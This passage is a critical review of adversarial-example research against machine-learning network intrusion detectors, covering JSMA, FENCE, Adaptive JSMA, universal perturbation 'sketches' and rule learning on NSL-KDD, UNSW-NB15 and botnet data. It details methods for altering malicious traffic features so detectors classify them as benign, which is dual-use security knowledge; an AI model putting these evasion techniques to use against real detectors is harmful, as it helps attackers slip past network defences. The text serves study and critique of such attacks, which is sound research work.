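Network records offer less room for a safe space, because many of their features are totals, averages or rates calculated from the same packets. Several early studies of intrusion detection applied JSMA to such data anyway. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain*, Rigaki tested JSMA and the fast gradient sign method in 2017. Her master's thesis, *Adversarial Deep Learning Against Intrusion Detection Classifiers*, reports that its attacks lowered detection accuracy by 5% to 28% with a 6.25% change to each sample. Sheatsley and colleagues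 list the thesis among the studies that ignored domain constraints. In *Deep Learning-Based Intrusion Detection With Adversaries* (2018), Wang ran JSMA and three other attacks developed for images on a detector trained on the NSL-KDD dataset. Grini and colleagues later found that standard attacks produced many invalid records on this dataset.

Clements, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Rallying Adversarial Techniques against Deep Learning for Network Security*, attacked Kitsune, a detector for networks of connected devices. Kitsune learns to reconstruct more than 100 statistics of normal traffic and raises an alarm when the reconstruction error $S$ passes a threshold $T$. It has no class scores for JSMA to use, so they added a layer with the outputs $S$ and $2T - S$. The derivatives of these two outputs are opposites, as they are for the probabilities of two classes, so JSMA selects the feature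 with the greatest effect on the reconstruction error.

They report that an attacker could fool the detector by changing as few as 1.38 features on average, though they don't attribute this figure to JSMA. But they changed the statistics directly, after the stage that calculates them from packets. They argue that an attacker who understood this stage could craft traffic with the required values. That is doubtful when the attack changes only one or two statistics, because statistics of the same packets tend to change together. Changing fewer features normally gives an attack fewer chances to break a rule, but the low l0 distance here may be a sign that the attack broke this one.

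### FENCE: changing related features together

Chernikova and Oprea (2019), in *FENCE*, built an attack for data in which such relations cannot be avoided. FENCE is not a version of JSMA, since it starts from gradient attacks with an l2 limit, but it also chooses one feature per round from the model's derivatives. The researchers first group related features into families and name one representative for each family. A round then works as follows:

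1. The attack computes the gradient of its objective for every feature it may change and selects the feature with the largest value.
2. If that feature has no relatives, the attack moves it along the gradient and pulls the record back within the l2 limit.
3. If it belongs to a family, the attack moves the family's representative and recalculates the other members. If the new record is too far from the original, the attack halves the change and tries again.
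4. It removes the selected feature from the search domain. The rounds end when the model predicts "benign" or the attack reaches its limit on rounds.

How the attack recalculates a family depends on the relation. If feature $i$ must equal feature $j$ divided by feature $k$, the attack moves $j$, keeps $k$ fixed and works out $i$:

$$x'_j = x_j - \alpha \nabla_j, \qquad x'_i = \frac{x'_j}{x_k}$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\nabla_j$ is the gradient for feature $j$. For example, if one machine made 15 connections to a web domain, the average per machine is also 15. If FENCE raises the total to 40, it sets the average to 40 too. An ordinary Carlini and Wagner attack on the same kind of record raised the total to 233.56 and the average to 59.94, which is impossible with a single machine. FENCE has similar rules for ranges, ratios, fixed sums and minimum and maximum values. It also supports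 one-hot columns, so in principle it can switch a flow from TCP to UDP in one move, which the image versions of JSMA cannot do.

Chernikova and Oprea tested FENCE on recorded botnet traffic from a Czech university, assuming that the attacker could add traffic but not remove any. This rule is also add-only, but it applies to the traffic rather than the features. An extra connection raises the total number of bytes, may set a new maximum or minimum, and can move an average in either direction.

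In individual connection records, the attacker could change only the bytes sent, packets sent and duration. FENCE always evaded the detector at an l2 distance of 2, but this detector was weak, with an F1 score of 0.70 (F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). A second detector had an F1 score of 0.97 and used 756 statistics summarising traffic on 17 ports over one-minute windows. FENCE evaded it in 99% of cases at a distance of 16, and its successful attacks at distances above 10 needed at most 12 extra connections.

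### Keeping the rules or repairing the damage

A separate test shows how much depends on when an attack applies the rules. Chernikova and Oprea trained a classifier to recognise malicious web domains from 89 features, of which the attacker could change 31. They attacked 412 malicious domains that it had identified correctly, with these results at an l2 distance of 20:

| Attack | Success | Keeps the relations? |
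|---|---|---|
| FENCE, lowering the malicious score within a distance limit | 98.3% | Yes |
| FENCE, balancing distance against the malicious score | 79% | Yes |
| Carlini and Wagner | 98% | No |
| Carlini and Wagner, then repair | 0.5% | Yes |

The repair kept the value of each family's representative and recalculated the rest. It left only 2 of the 412 attacks successful, which the paper misprints as 0.005%. The Carlini and Wagner attack had changed almost every feature, so recalculating the dependent ones discarded much of what had fooled the classifier. FENCE changed about four features on average and took the relations into account at every step. It obeyed the same relations as the repaired attack and nearly always succeeded, so the repaired attack's low success rate doesn't show that the relations protect this classifier. A better repair might succeed more often, because this one didn't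 try to keep the record misclassified.

Choosing the feature by gradient mattered less here than on DREBIN. A version that chose features at random still succeeded 91.7% of the time, but this fell to 57% when the size of the changes was also random. A distance of 20 may be large enough for many different changes to work.

The 98.3% also depends on what Chernikova and Oprea let the attacker change. In one example, FENCE raised a domain's registration age from 349 to 3,616, which a real attacker could do only by registering the domain and waiting. They acknowledge this difficulty and say that FENCE could treat the feature as immutable, but they don't report how often it would then succeed. Their rules also allow some impossible values. In the impossible record with one machine, they give 233.56 as the correct average because it matches the total, although nobody can make a fraction of a connection.

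Training the classifier on FENCE's own examples cut the attack's success rate to 16.5% and left the classifier's accuracy on unaltered domains about the same. The training took 11 passes through the data, at about seven hours each.

FENCE guarantees only that the records it produces satisfy the relations someone has written down, and each new dataset needs its own families, representatives and update rules. In 2020, Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues adapted JSMA itself to obey domain constraints on network data.

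## 2020: Adaptive JSMA and the test with frozen features

Adaptive JSMA (AJSMA), the attack by Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues, can lower feature values as well as raise them. After each change, it adjusts the rest of the record to fit the flow's protocol. It fooled intrusion detectors almost every time. The researchers concluded that the constraints of network data add no robustness, but Sheatsley and colleagues reversed that conclusion in 2021 with a different attack. In 2022, Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues published a revised version of the 2020 work as *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. It reports the same experiments and adds a discussion of what an attacker would have to do on a live network.

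### Raising or lowering

An attacker using the original JSMA decides before the first round whether the whole attack will raise features or lower them. AJSMA considers both directions in every round and makes the highest-scoring change. A feature qualifies whenever its effect on the target class and its combined effect on the other classes have opposite signs. If raising the feature helps the target, AJSMA raises it, and if raising it hurts the target, AJSMA lowers it. The score is still the product of the two effects, ignoring the sign. The four-feature example from the original attack now looks like this:

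| Feature | Target derivative | Sum of the other derivatives | Score | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | -0.20 | 0.06 | Raise |
| 2 | -0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Lower |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | – |
| 4 | 0.10 | -0.30 | 0.03 | Raise |

AJSMA lowers feature 2, which the increasing attack could not select. If feature 2 is immutable, the attacker removes it from the search domain and AJSMA raises feature 1 instead. Feature 3 still scores zero, because changing it moves the outputs for the target class and its rivals in the same direction.

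These are derivatives of the logits. With probabilities, the two effects would always have opposite signs, so AJSMA could use every feature with a nonzero derivative by either increasing or decreasing it.

Sheatsley and colleagues report that the extra freedom directly improved JSMA's success rate, though they don't say by how much. On network data, AJSMA also assumes more about the attacker than the earlier add-only attacks on malware and botnet detectors did, because it can lower the number of bytes in a flow, even if those bytes carry the attack.

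### The protocol as a primary feature

The other change concerns domain constraints. Sheatsley and colleagues define a primary feature as one that limits the values of other features once it has a particular value. Features that impose no such limits are secondary. On network data, the natural primary feature is the transport protocol. TCP sets up a connection before sending data, UDP sends packets without one, and ICMP carries control messages such as pings. The protocol determines which services a flow can use and which flags it can carry. Each rule has the form

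$$\forall x \in X:\; x_k \Rightarrow (x_1 \in Y_1) \wedge (x_2 \in Y_2) \wedge \dots \wedge (x_n \in Y_n)$$

where $X$ is the dataset, $x_k$ is the primary feature and $Y_i$ is the set of values that feature $i$ may take when $x_k$ holds. For example, if a flow uses TCP, its port number must lie between 1 and 65,535.

The researchers picked the protocol by hand, based on their knowledge of networks and on looking at the data. They also tried ranking groups of features by how strongly they correlate with all the others. Timing features ranked slightly above protocols, but mainly because they correlate with one another. The researchers suggest that a program could find primary features by itself once such duplicates are removed. Correlation is only a rough guide, since two features can rise and fall together without either restricting the other.

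AJSMA keeps a list $h(k)$ of the features that each protocol $k$ allows. After the saliency map has selected a feature $p$, the attack checks it against these lists:

1. If $p$ is itself a protocol column, AJSMA switches the flow to that protocol.
2. If only one protocol allows $p$, the flow must use that protocol, and AJSMA switches it if necessary.
3. If two or more protocols allow $p$, the flow keeps its protocol as long as that protocol is one of them. Otherwise AJSMA switches to the permitted protocol with the highest saliency score.
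4. After any switch, AJSMA sets every feature that the new protocol doesn't allow to 0.

It then removes $p$ from the search domain. If the choice has tied the flow to one protocol, AJSMA also removes all features that protocol forbids.

Sheatsley and colleagues illustrate this with a UDP flow whose service is TFTP, a simple file-transfer protocol. The saliency map recommends changing the service to FTP, which runs only over TCP:

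| Stage | TCP | UDP | TFTP service | FTP service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original flow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After the service change | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After the rule check | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The middle row represents impossible traffic. The rule check repairs it immediately by changing both protocol columns together, which the image versions of JSMA cannot do. The researchers include these extra changes in the l0 distance, so this one decision adds four encoded columns to the count, although it changes only two features of the original table.

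The rules still let AJSMA change a flow's protocol. A UDP flow cannot carry a TCP flag, but AJSMA can choose one anyway, because the rule check then turns the flow into a TCP flow. The search domain initially contains every mutable feature, so the first choice can be any of them. The domain shrinks only after a choice has fixed the protocol, and the attack cannot switch protocol after that.

The saliency score also leaves out the other changes that a switch forces. In the example, it measures the effect of changing the service, but not of changing the protocol or setting forbidden features to 0. These forced changes could push the flow back towards "malicious". AJSMA calculates new derivatives in the next round, which may let it compensate, but it cannot undo the switch.

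### Gaps in the rule check

Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, complain that it is unclear how AJSMA enforces its constraints and validates its results. The published steps give some grounds for this. For example, if AJSMA selects the UDP column in a TCP flow that uses HTTP, it switches the protocol to UDP and sets the HTTP column to 0, because UDP doesn't allow that service. The published steps don't then select a UDP service, so the flow would have no service.

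A similar question arises when a flow changes service within TCP, such as from HTTP to FTP. The HTTP column has to go to 0, but TCP allows both services, so the rule check would not clear either column. In the paper's example, the service change is complete before the check begins. The program may therefore handle one-hot columns in a separate step that the paper doesn't describe.

The size of each change is also unclear because the paper doesn't report the step $\theta$. AJSMA removes a feature from the search domain after selecting it, so each feature normally changes only once, by an amount that $\theta$ determines. Without that value, readers can't tell whether a single change raised scaled counts straight to their maximum.

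### Rules from a single sighting

Nobody gave Sheatsley and colleagues a list of which features each protocol allows, so they extracted one from the training data. Their rule is that a protocol allows a feature if at least one training record contains both. For a numerical feature, this presumably means that at least one record with that protocol has a value other than 0. On NSL-KDD, they obtained these numbers of permitted columns:

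| Kind of feature | Allowed with TCP | Allowed with UDP | Allowed with ICMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic connection | 81 | 12 | 14 |
| Content | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Timing | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Host | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| All | 112 | 27 | 29 |

TCP gives the attacker by far the most options, partly because most flows in the dataset use it, so each combination has more chances to appear.

The procedure forbids legal traffic that is absent from the data, and it can also permit impossible traffic. A single corrupt record is enough to permit a combination permanently, because the rule ignores how often the features occurred together.

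The published list for UDP omits the numbers of bytes sent and received, although UDP flows carry data. The list contains only 8 of the 12 basic features in the table above, so the byte counts may be missing only from the printed version. If the program also omitted them, AJSMA would set both to 0 whenever it switched a flow to UDP.

For numerical features, the rule records only whether a feature may be present, not which values occur with which protocol. A continuous feature may take any value on its scale from 0 to 1, so the rule allows a UDP flow to have a duration that only TCP flows reach.

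The constraints include no numerical relations between features. Sheatsley and colleagues note that some timing features are direct inverses of one another, such as the share of recent connections to the same service and the share to different services. All three protocols allow both features, so AJSMA can raise one without changing the other.

Grini and colleagues, who reused the idea of primary features on NSL-KDD, say the earlier work gave too little attention to numerical dependencies, such as those involving duration, packet sizes and byte counts. Their own filter does little more to enforce them. It checks only the encoding of each column and whether the service and flag suit the protocol, not whether a duration is compatible with a byte count.

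The rule also misses combinations of three or more features, because it compares each feature only with the protocol. In NSL-KDD, one column records how a connection ended and another records whether anyone logged in. Suppose the training data contain the first two of these invented records:

| Record | Protocol | Connection | Logged in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | TCP | No reply | No |
| Observed | TCP | Completed | Yes |
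| Altered | TCP | No reply | Yes |

The altered record describes a login to a machine that never replied. The rule accepts it because "no reply" and "logged in" each occurred with TCP in at least one record.

This weakness affects the changes that AJSMA made most often. In nearly all of its altered NSL-KDD flows, it set the service to IRC, a chat protocol, and raised the number of operations on access-control files. The rule ensures only that each change on its own matches some TCP flow, so it would allow both together even if no IRC connection had ever touched an access-control file.

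### Two network datasets

NSL-KDD is a cleaned version of KDD Cup 99, a dataset from a 1999 data-mining competition. Tavallaee, Lu and colleagues found that the original contained a huge number of redundant records. According to the University of New Brunswick, which distributes NSL-KDD, the redundancy biased learning algorithms towards frequent records and kept them from learning rare ones. FKIE-CAD, a German cyber-defence research group, traces the underlying traffic to nine weeks of synthetic network activity from a 1998 evaluation and advises using the dataset "with reservations, if at all". The university still considers NSL-KDD an effective benchmark for comparing detection methods.

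Sheatsley and colleagues used 125,973 training records and 22,543 test records. Each has 41 features, which describe basic properties of the connection, its content, traffic in the previous two seconds, and the history of the hosts involved. One-hot encoding expands these to 123 columns. A record is either benign or belongs to one of four attack classes: denial of service, probes that look for weaknesses, attempts by outsiders to gain access to a machine (R2L), and attempts by ordinary users to gain administrator rights (U2R).

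UNSW-NB15 is a newer dataset from the Australian Centre for Cyber Security, which generated normal and malicious traffic with the commercial tool IXIA PerfectStorm. It has nine attack classes and 48 features, which become 196 columns. The researchers used 175,341 records for training and 83,332 for testing.

They divided each dataset's training data into five parts and trained a separate network on each part. The NSL-KDD networks had hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons and an average test accuracy of 77%. The UNSW-NB15 networks reached 75%. The researchers describe these figures as consistent with earlier work and cite 77.41% as the best reported accuracy on NSL-KDD for networks of this type.

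### Nearly every attempt succeeds

In one NSL-KDD run, for example, the researchers took half of the test set, 11,272 flows, and tried to get malicious flows classified as benign. They excluded the 4,856 flows that were benign and the 2,532 malicious flows that the network already classified as benign, and attacked the remaining 3,884.

AJSMA succeeded on 100% of the denial-of-service and R2L flows and 99% of the probes. For U2R, the 2022 version gives a success rate of 3.99%, which is probably a misprint. The 2020 version lists each class by number, and "3.99%" appears where "3:99%" would fit the pattern. The attack changed an average of about 4.18 of the 123 columns (3.39%). Switching a one-hot feature changes two columns, so an average attack may have altered only two or three features of the original table.

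By the same counts, the detector missed 2,532 of 6,416 malicious flows, or 39%, before anyone altered them. The success rates rightly exclude these flows, but a network that makes so many mistakes on unaltered data may also be unusually vulnerable to attack.

Sheatsley and colleagues ran AJSMA on MNIST digits and German traffic signs (GTSRB) to compare network data with data that has no domain constraints. They also tested whether altered inputs that fooled one model would fool the other four. The last column shows the average of their published transfer rates.

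| Dataset | Columns | Model accuracy | Success on the attacked network | Average transfer to the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 123 | 77% | 99–100% | 68% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 196 | 75% | 100% | 79% |
| MNIST | 784 | 98% | 99–100% | 21% |
| GTSRB | 2,700 | 82% | 94–99% | 1.5% |

The researchers infer from this that the constraints offer no robustness. The comparison with images supports this only weakly, because the datasets differ in much more than their constraints. The network datasets have fewer features and, according to Sheatsley and colleagues, more features whose values are heavily skewed towards one class. Either difference could make a model easier to fool and hide any protection the rules provide. A cleaner test, which the paper does not report, would run AJSMA on the same NSL-KDD networks with the rule check switched off.

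The success rates on their own are better evidence. If AJSMA succeeds on at least 99% of the flows while obeying the rules, removing the rules could raise its success rate by at most one percentage point. The rules therefore barely protected these networks, although they may have forced the attack to change more features. This assumes that the altered flows obeyed the rules. The researchers relied on AJSMA to ensure this and reported no independent check. The rules were also loose, so the experiment provides little evidence about stricter ones.

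Grini and colleagues later judged JSMA the most practical of the seven attacks they tested on NSL-KDD, because it changes few features. They used ordinary JSMA and applied a filter afterwards, so their result supports using an l0 attack but doesn't confirm AJSMA's success rates.

The transfer rates show how many of the altered flows that fooled one network were also classified as benign by another. The second network might have classified some of those flows as benign without any alteration, since each network misses many malicious flows and they don't all miss the same ones. Sheatsley and colleagues don't report how often this happened, so the rates overstate the effect of the attack by an unknown amount.

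The attack transferred less well to other kinds of model. On NSL-KDD, the altered flows fooled support vector machines 43% of the time on average, logistic regression 36%, decision trees 33% and nearest-neighbour classifiers 25%. The researchers suggest this is because AJSMA stops as soon as an input crosses the boundary between classes, and another model's boundary may lie slightly further away. They expect that letting the attack run for more rounds would improve transfer but change more features.

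### One change for every flow

AJSMA computes a separate change for each flow. In the same work, Sheatsley and colleagues looked for universal perturbations, each a single set of changes that fools a model on many inputs. An attacker could prepare one in advance and apply it to each new flow without calculating more derivatives.

Their method, Histogram Sketch Generation, starts by running AJSMA on half of the test set. It counts how often the attack raised or lowered each feature, including the changes that the rule check forced. It then takes the $n$ most frequent changes and applies them to all the flows in the other half. The researchers call this fixed set of changes an adversarial sketch. These are the averages of their published rates:

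| Dataset | Changes in the sketch | Success on the source network | Success on the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 9 | 96% | 96% |
| MNIST | 41 | 35% | 19% |
| GTSRB | 104 | 34% | 11% |

On NSL-KDD, three changes were sometimes enough to fool a network on more than 80% of the test inputs. The sketches transferred well to support vector machines (86%) and logistic regression (81%), but much less well to nearest-neighbour classifiers (38%) and decision trees (27%).

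The researchers traced part of this fragility to the data. In NSL-KDD, flows that use IRC and flows with many operations on access-control files are overwhelmingly benign. A network can learn to associate these features with benign traffic, and a sketch then only has to add them. This weakness in the network is serious, but its severity depends on a quirk of synthetic traffic from 1998. The results on UNSW-NB15, however, suggest that the problem isn't confined to one dataset.

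The published method doesn't ensure that the sketches obey the domain constraints, although Sheatsley and colleagues say they do. The histogram combines changes from many flows. Each change was compatible with the flow it came from, but the most frequent changes need not be compatible with one another or with a new flow. For example, a sketch that sets the service to IRC must also clear whichever service the flow used before. NSL-KDD has about 70 services, and a fixed list of six changes cannot clear them all. Either the program clears the old service in a step that the paper doesn't describe, or many of the altered flows have two services at once.

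The histogram may also be useful to defenders. They could run AJSMA on their own detector, find the most common changes and watch for flows that show them. An attacker who knew about this could choose less common changes, but would probably need more of them.

### Freezing features at random

An attacker's altered flow must obey the protocol and also remain an attack. A denial-of-service flow, for instance, still has to deny service. Sheatsley and colleagues considered whether adversarial examples might become impossible once the features that make a flow malicious cannot change.

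They didn't try to identify those features. Instead, they argued that if AJSMA still worked with almost any large group of features frozen, it wouldn't matter which ones carried the attack. To test this, they trained a new network on the whole NSL-KDD training set and selected the flows that it classified most confidently. They ranked flows by the probability of the correct class minus the combined probability of the others. Since probabilities add up to 1, this difference is

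$$F_y - \sum_{j \neq y} F_j = F_y - (1 - F_y) = 2F_y - 1$$

where $F_y$ is the probability of the correct class, so the ranking is the same as ranking by $F_y$ itself. They took 100 flows from each attack class except R2L, where the network had classified only 17 correctly, which gave 317 flows in total.

They then froze between 1 and 41 of the original features by removing them from the initial search domain. Freezing the service meant removing all of its columns. When there were 1,500 or fewer ways to choose a given number of features, they tested every one, and otherwise they tested 1,500 at random. This produced 55,723 sets:

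| Features frozen | Sets tested for each number | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 40 | 41 | 82 |
| 2 or 39 | 820 | 1,640 |
| 3 to 38 | 1,500 | 54,000 |
| 41 | 1 | 1 |

The paper reports crafting 17,664,191 adversarial examples in this experiment. That number is exactly 317 × 55,723, so it is the number of attempts, including the 317 in which every feature was frozen and the attack could not change anything.

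AJSMA's success rate didn't begin to fall significantly until only about 12 of the 41 features could still change. With five changeable features, it was just under 50%. Sheatsley and colleagues conclude that even stricter constraints would have little effect on the attacker's success. They add that a defender probably couldn't solve the problem by deleting the most skewed features, because the attack didn't depend on just a few of them.

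The experiment has three strengths. The researchers made the task harder than average by choosing the flows that the network classified most confidently. They also kept the protocol rules in force, so the attack faced both kinds of limit at once. Finally, they tested enough sets that a few lucky choices couldn't account for the result.

However, some frozen features may have changed anyway. Removing a feature from the search domain stops AJSMA from selecting it, but the published rule check can still change it. For example, if the protocol is frozen but the service is not, AJSMA can change the service of a UDP flow to FTP. The rule check then switches the flow to TCP, even though the protocol is frozen, and can also set other frozen features to 0. To prevent this, the program would have to reject the change to FTP. The paper doesn't mention doing this, and if the program didn't, the success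 rates with many frozen features are too high.

The average over random sets also combines sets that give the attacker very different numbers of options. Service, protocol and flag are single features in the original table, but service alone has about 70 columns. About a third of all possible sets of five changeable features include at least one of these three, and those sets give the attacker many more options than five numerical features would. The success rate of just under 50% could therefore come from some sets where the attack nearly always succeeds and others where it rarely does.

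### Would the flow still be an attack?

Random freezing almost never freezes the features that matter for a particular attack. Suppose that ten of the 41 features make a certain flow malicious. If the attacker controls five features at random, the probability that none of the ten is among them is

$$\frac{\binom{31}{5}}{\binom{41}{5}} = \frac{169{,}911}{749{,}398} \approx 0.23$$

In the other 77% of cases, the attacker can change at least one feature the attack depends on. With 12 changeable features, where the success rate was only beginning to fall, the probability that all ten are frozen drops to about 2%. So the part of the experiment with the highest success rates rarely tested the situation the researchers were worried about.

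This matters if the network relies more on the features that carry an attack than on others, as a good detector should. Freezing those features would then reduce AJSMA's success more than freezing a random group of the same size, so the experiment would overstate the danger. But the NSL-KDD networks may not have been good detectors, since the most common way to fool them was to add signs of benign traffic. For example, raising the number of operations on access-control files doesn't undo a flood of packets. On such a network, freezing the features that define the flood might leave AJSMA nearly as successful as before. The published results don't show which case is closer to the truth, because they give only the average for each number of changeable features.

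An intruder attacking a web server cannot switch to IRC, a chat service, and still reach the same program. The service feature should therefore be frozen for that attack, but AJSMA changed it in nearly every successful NSL-KDD example. An intruder scanning for any open service might be able to switch.

A more direct test would freeze a specified list of features for each type of attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2020), which uses the same two datasets, identifies flow duration as something an attacker can change without affecting how the protocol works. Chernikova and Oprea had already limited one of their botnet attacks to a list of three features. Lists like these require judgements that Sheatsley and colleagues wanted to avoid, and a feature that is harmless to change in one attack may be essential in another. But such lists address whether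 an attack still works after its features are changed, which a random list cannot do.

Replaying the altered traffic would be even more convincing, but the researchers didn't attempt it. They argue that an attack's success depends on its setting, so a fair test would need a network like the one that produced the data. For NSL-KDD, that would mean hardware and software from the 1990s. Some attacks also have no obvious measure of success. For example, it is hard to say whether the information gathered by a probe was useful to the attacker.

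This gap was common in the field. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) separates studies that change only the feature vector from those that change the network stream. It criticises a 2018 attack on NSL-KDD for not explaining how to produce traffic with the required features. *A Deeper Analysis of Adversarial Examples in Intrusion Detection* observes that researchers had paid little attention to whether adversarial examples are practical in complete network attacks.

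In the 2022 version, Sheatsley and colleagues accept that AJSMA works only on features and call building a matching flow by hand intractable. They suggest using a traffic generator instead. IXIA PerfectStorm, which produced the malicious flows in UNSW-NB15, accepts specifications for the network, the service and the attack, so an attacker could in principle use it to generate a flow that matches an altered record. They didn't try this. It would be especially difficult for features that summarise other connections, such as the number of recent connections to the same machine, because generating a single flow doesn't determine their values.

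## 2021: learning the rules and value ranges from data

The 2020 rules compared each feature only with the protocol, which the researchers had picked by hand. In 2021, Sheatsley and colleagues replaced this method with an algorithm that considers all the features together and requires no knowledge of networks. They also added a limit, which AJSMA lacked, that keeps an altered flow within the values recorded for its class.

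### Deleting every rule that the data break

The learning algorithm is adapted from Valiant's *A theory of the learnable* (1984). It lists every possible rule of a certain form and deletes any rule that an observed record breaks. It needs only valid records, which suits network data because nobody collects examples of impossible traffic.

Each rule is a clause, a list of conditions joined by "or", so a record satisfies it by meeting at least one condition. In the 2021 version, each clause has one condition per feature, which gives a set of values for that feature. The set cannot contain all of the feature's values, because every record would then satisfy the clause. A record is valid if it satisfies every clause that the algorithm has kept.

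Sheatsley and colleagues illustrate this with a protocol that is either 0 or 1 and a service that is A, B or C. Suppose that 0 is TCP, 1 is UDP, A is SSH (remote login), B is DNS (name lookup) and C is NTP (clock synchronisation). The data contain (0,A), (0,B), (1,B) and (1,C). There are two possible sets for the protocol and six for the service, which gives 12 candidate clauses. This table shows a record that breaks each deleted clause:

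| Set of services | "Protocol is 0, or service is in the set" | "Protocol is 1, or service is in the set" |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1,B) | (0,B) |
| B | (1,C) | (0,A) |
| C | (1,B) | (0,A) |
| A, B | (1,C) | Kept |
| A, C | (1,B) | (0,B) |
| B, C | Kept | (0,A) |

The algorithm keeps two clauses. "Protocol is 0, or service is B or C" rejects only (1,A), which is SSH over UDP. "Protocol is 1, or service is A or B" rejects only (0,C), which is NTP over TCP. Together, the clauses accept exactly the four observed pairs.

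As with the 2020 rules, one corrupt record can undo this. A flow wrongly recorded as (1,A) would make the algorithm delete the clause that forbids SSH over UDP. Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes noise-free data. *Approximate Denial Constraints* (Livshits, Heidari and colleagues, 2020) describes a more tolerant kind of rule from database research, the denial constraint, which an algorithm can keep despite a few exceptions.

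### Turning numbers into bins

Conditions based on sets of values work for protocols and services, but a continuous feature may have a different value in almost every record. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore group its values with OPTICS, a clustering algorithm that doesn't require the number of clusters in advance. Each cluster becomes a bin, and the rule learner treats the bins as categories. A condition might then require a value from 0.25 to 0.50 or from 0.75 to 1.00.

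The rules cannot detect changes within a bin. Suppose a flow's total bytes must equal its packet count multiplied by its average packet size. An attack can raise the total without changing the other two values, and as long as the total stays in its bin, the rules treat the record as unchanged. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of binned rules in *CaFA*, and add that dependencies within a bin could matter most for the small changes that many attacks make.

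### How k sets the strictness

In Sheatsley and colleagues' method, the parameter $k$ is the number of values in each condition's set. In Valiant's original work, $k$ instead limits the number of conditions in a clause. With Valiant's parameter, a clause of two conditions can express a rule about two features, such as that a flow is not UDP or has no TCP flag. In the 2021 version, every clause also contains a condition for each of the other features, so a record can satisfy the clause through a feature unrelated to protocols or flags.

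The paper demonstrates $k$ on a small domain with two features. The first can be A, B, C or D, and the second can be 1, 2, 3 or 4, so there are 16 combinations. Only four appear in the data: (A,4), (B,4), (C,4) and (D,1).

At $k=1$, each clause contains one value of each feature, such as "first is A or second is 4". The pair (D,1) violates that clause. Of the 16 candidates, only "first is D or second is 4" remains. It allows the 7 combinations in D's column or 4's row.

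| k | Candidate clauses | Clauses kept | Combinations accepted | Accepted but never observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 7 | (D,2), (D,3), (D,4) |
| 2 | 36 | 12 | 5 | (D,4) |
| 3 | 16 | 12 | 4 | None |

At $k=3$, each clause leaves out one value of each feature, so it rejects exactly one combination. Each of the four observed pairs eliminates one clause, and the remaining 12 clauses reject every other pair. An attacker who had to obey these rules could only submit copies of training records, and would succeed only where the model already makes mistakes on those records.

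Sheatsley and colleagues used $k=1$ in their experiments to study the least restricted attacker. They proved that any record rejected at one value of $k$ is also rejected at every higher value, so for a given set of bins, $k=1$ accepts the most records.

How permissive it is in absolute terms depends on the number of values per feature. The proof assumes at least three, but a yes-or-no feature has only two, so a set of one value leaves out just one, and $k=1$ is the memorising setting. In another of the paper's examples, with two yes-or-no features and the observations (no, no) and (yes, yes), the learned rules accept those two records and reject the other two.

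The NSL-KDD experiment may have been close to this situation. It used nine numerical features, a yes-or-no feature and a flag recording how the connection ended. OPTICS found 18 clusters, an average of two per numerical feature. If the clusters were spread evenly, the flag was the only feature with more than two values, and the rules were close to a list of the bin combinations that occur in the data. An attacker could still change values freely within each bin, but could move between bins little more freely than under the strictest setting.

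### Soundness and completeness at k = 1

A rule set is sound if everything it accepts is valid, and complete if it accepts everything that is valid. The paper claims at one point that the learned rules are always sound, however few records the algorithm learns from. This is true only if the algorithm starts from clauses with sets of every size.

Valiant's guarantee, as Collins (1999) summarises it, is only that the true rule accepts any record that the learned rule accepts. Valid records never break a true clause, so the algorithm never deletes one. But it cannot keep a clause that wasn't on the initial list. In the protocol example, both surviving clauses have sets of two services. At $k=1$, the list contains only the top three rows of the table, and records in the data break all three, so the algorithm deletes them. It ends up with no rules and accepts SSH over UDP, so the paper's illustration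 of a learned rule doesn't work at the setting used in its experiments.

The 4-by-4 domain leads to the same conclusion, because the $k=1$ rule accepts three invalid combinations if D requires 1. Sheatsley and colleagues describe $k$ as a way to trade soundness for rules that generalise. Only the largest $k$ guarantees soundness, and it does so for bins rather than exact values, because the rules accept any value in the same bin as an observed one.

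As the paper claims, the rules at $k=1$ do accept every record the algorithm learned from, and they accept at least as much as the rules for any higher $k$. They can still be incomplete, because the $k=1$ rule would reject (A,1) if it were legal in the 4-by-4 domain but missing from the data.

This weakens the description of the $k=1$ attacker as the "worst case". The $k=1$ attacker is the least restricted of those who must obey rules learned this way, but a real attacker has to obey only the true rules and could use valid records that the learned rules forbid. The learned rules can also permit records that no real attacker could produce. An attack's success rate under the learned rules could therefore be lower or higher than under the true rules.

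Ben-Tov and colleagues measured both properties on data from a bank's marketing campaign. They learned about 51,000 clauses at $k=1$ and found that 99.1% of unseen customer records satisfied all of them. To test soundness, they altered valid records so that each broke one of four rules that Deutch and Frost, two members of the team, had identified in 2019. Under one of these rules, the outcome of the previous campaign must be "unknown" if the bank has never contacted the customer before. The learned clauses caught only 7.9% of the altered records.

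A clause rejects a record only if the record fails the condition on every feature. The bank data have 11 features, so a record with one impossible pair of values can easily satisfy each clause through one of the other nine features. The 7.9% figure doesn't apply directly to NSL-KDD, because Ben-Tov and colleagues used a different clustering method and four bins per continuous feature, which makes $k=1$ looser than with two bins.

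Sheatsley and colleagues checked their NSL-KDD rules with a few test queries. The rules correctly rejected records in which a refused connection had transferred data, as well as replies to "land" packets, which have the same source and destination address and port. These checks show that the algorithm learned some real rules, but they don't provide a rate like the one for the bank data. The researchers also found a learned rule about how failed connections to a service are spread across machines. This pattern came almost exclusively from probe attacks, so it describes how the recorded attackers behaved. A future attacker could behave differently without violating any protocol.

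### Keeping an altered flow typical of its class

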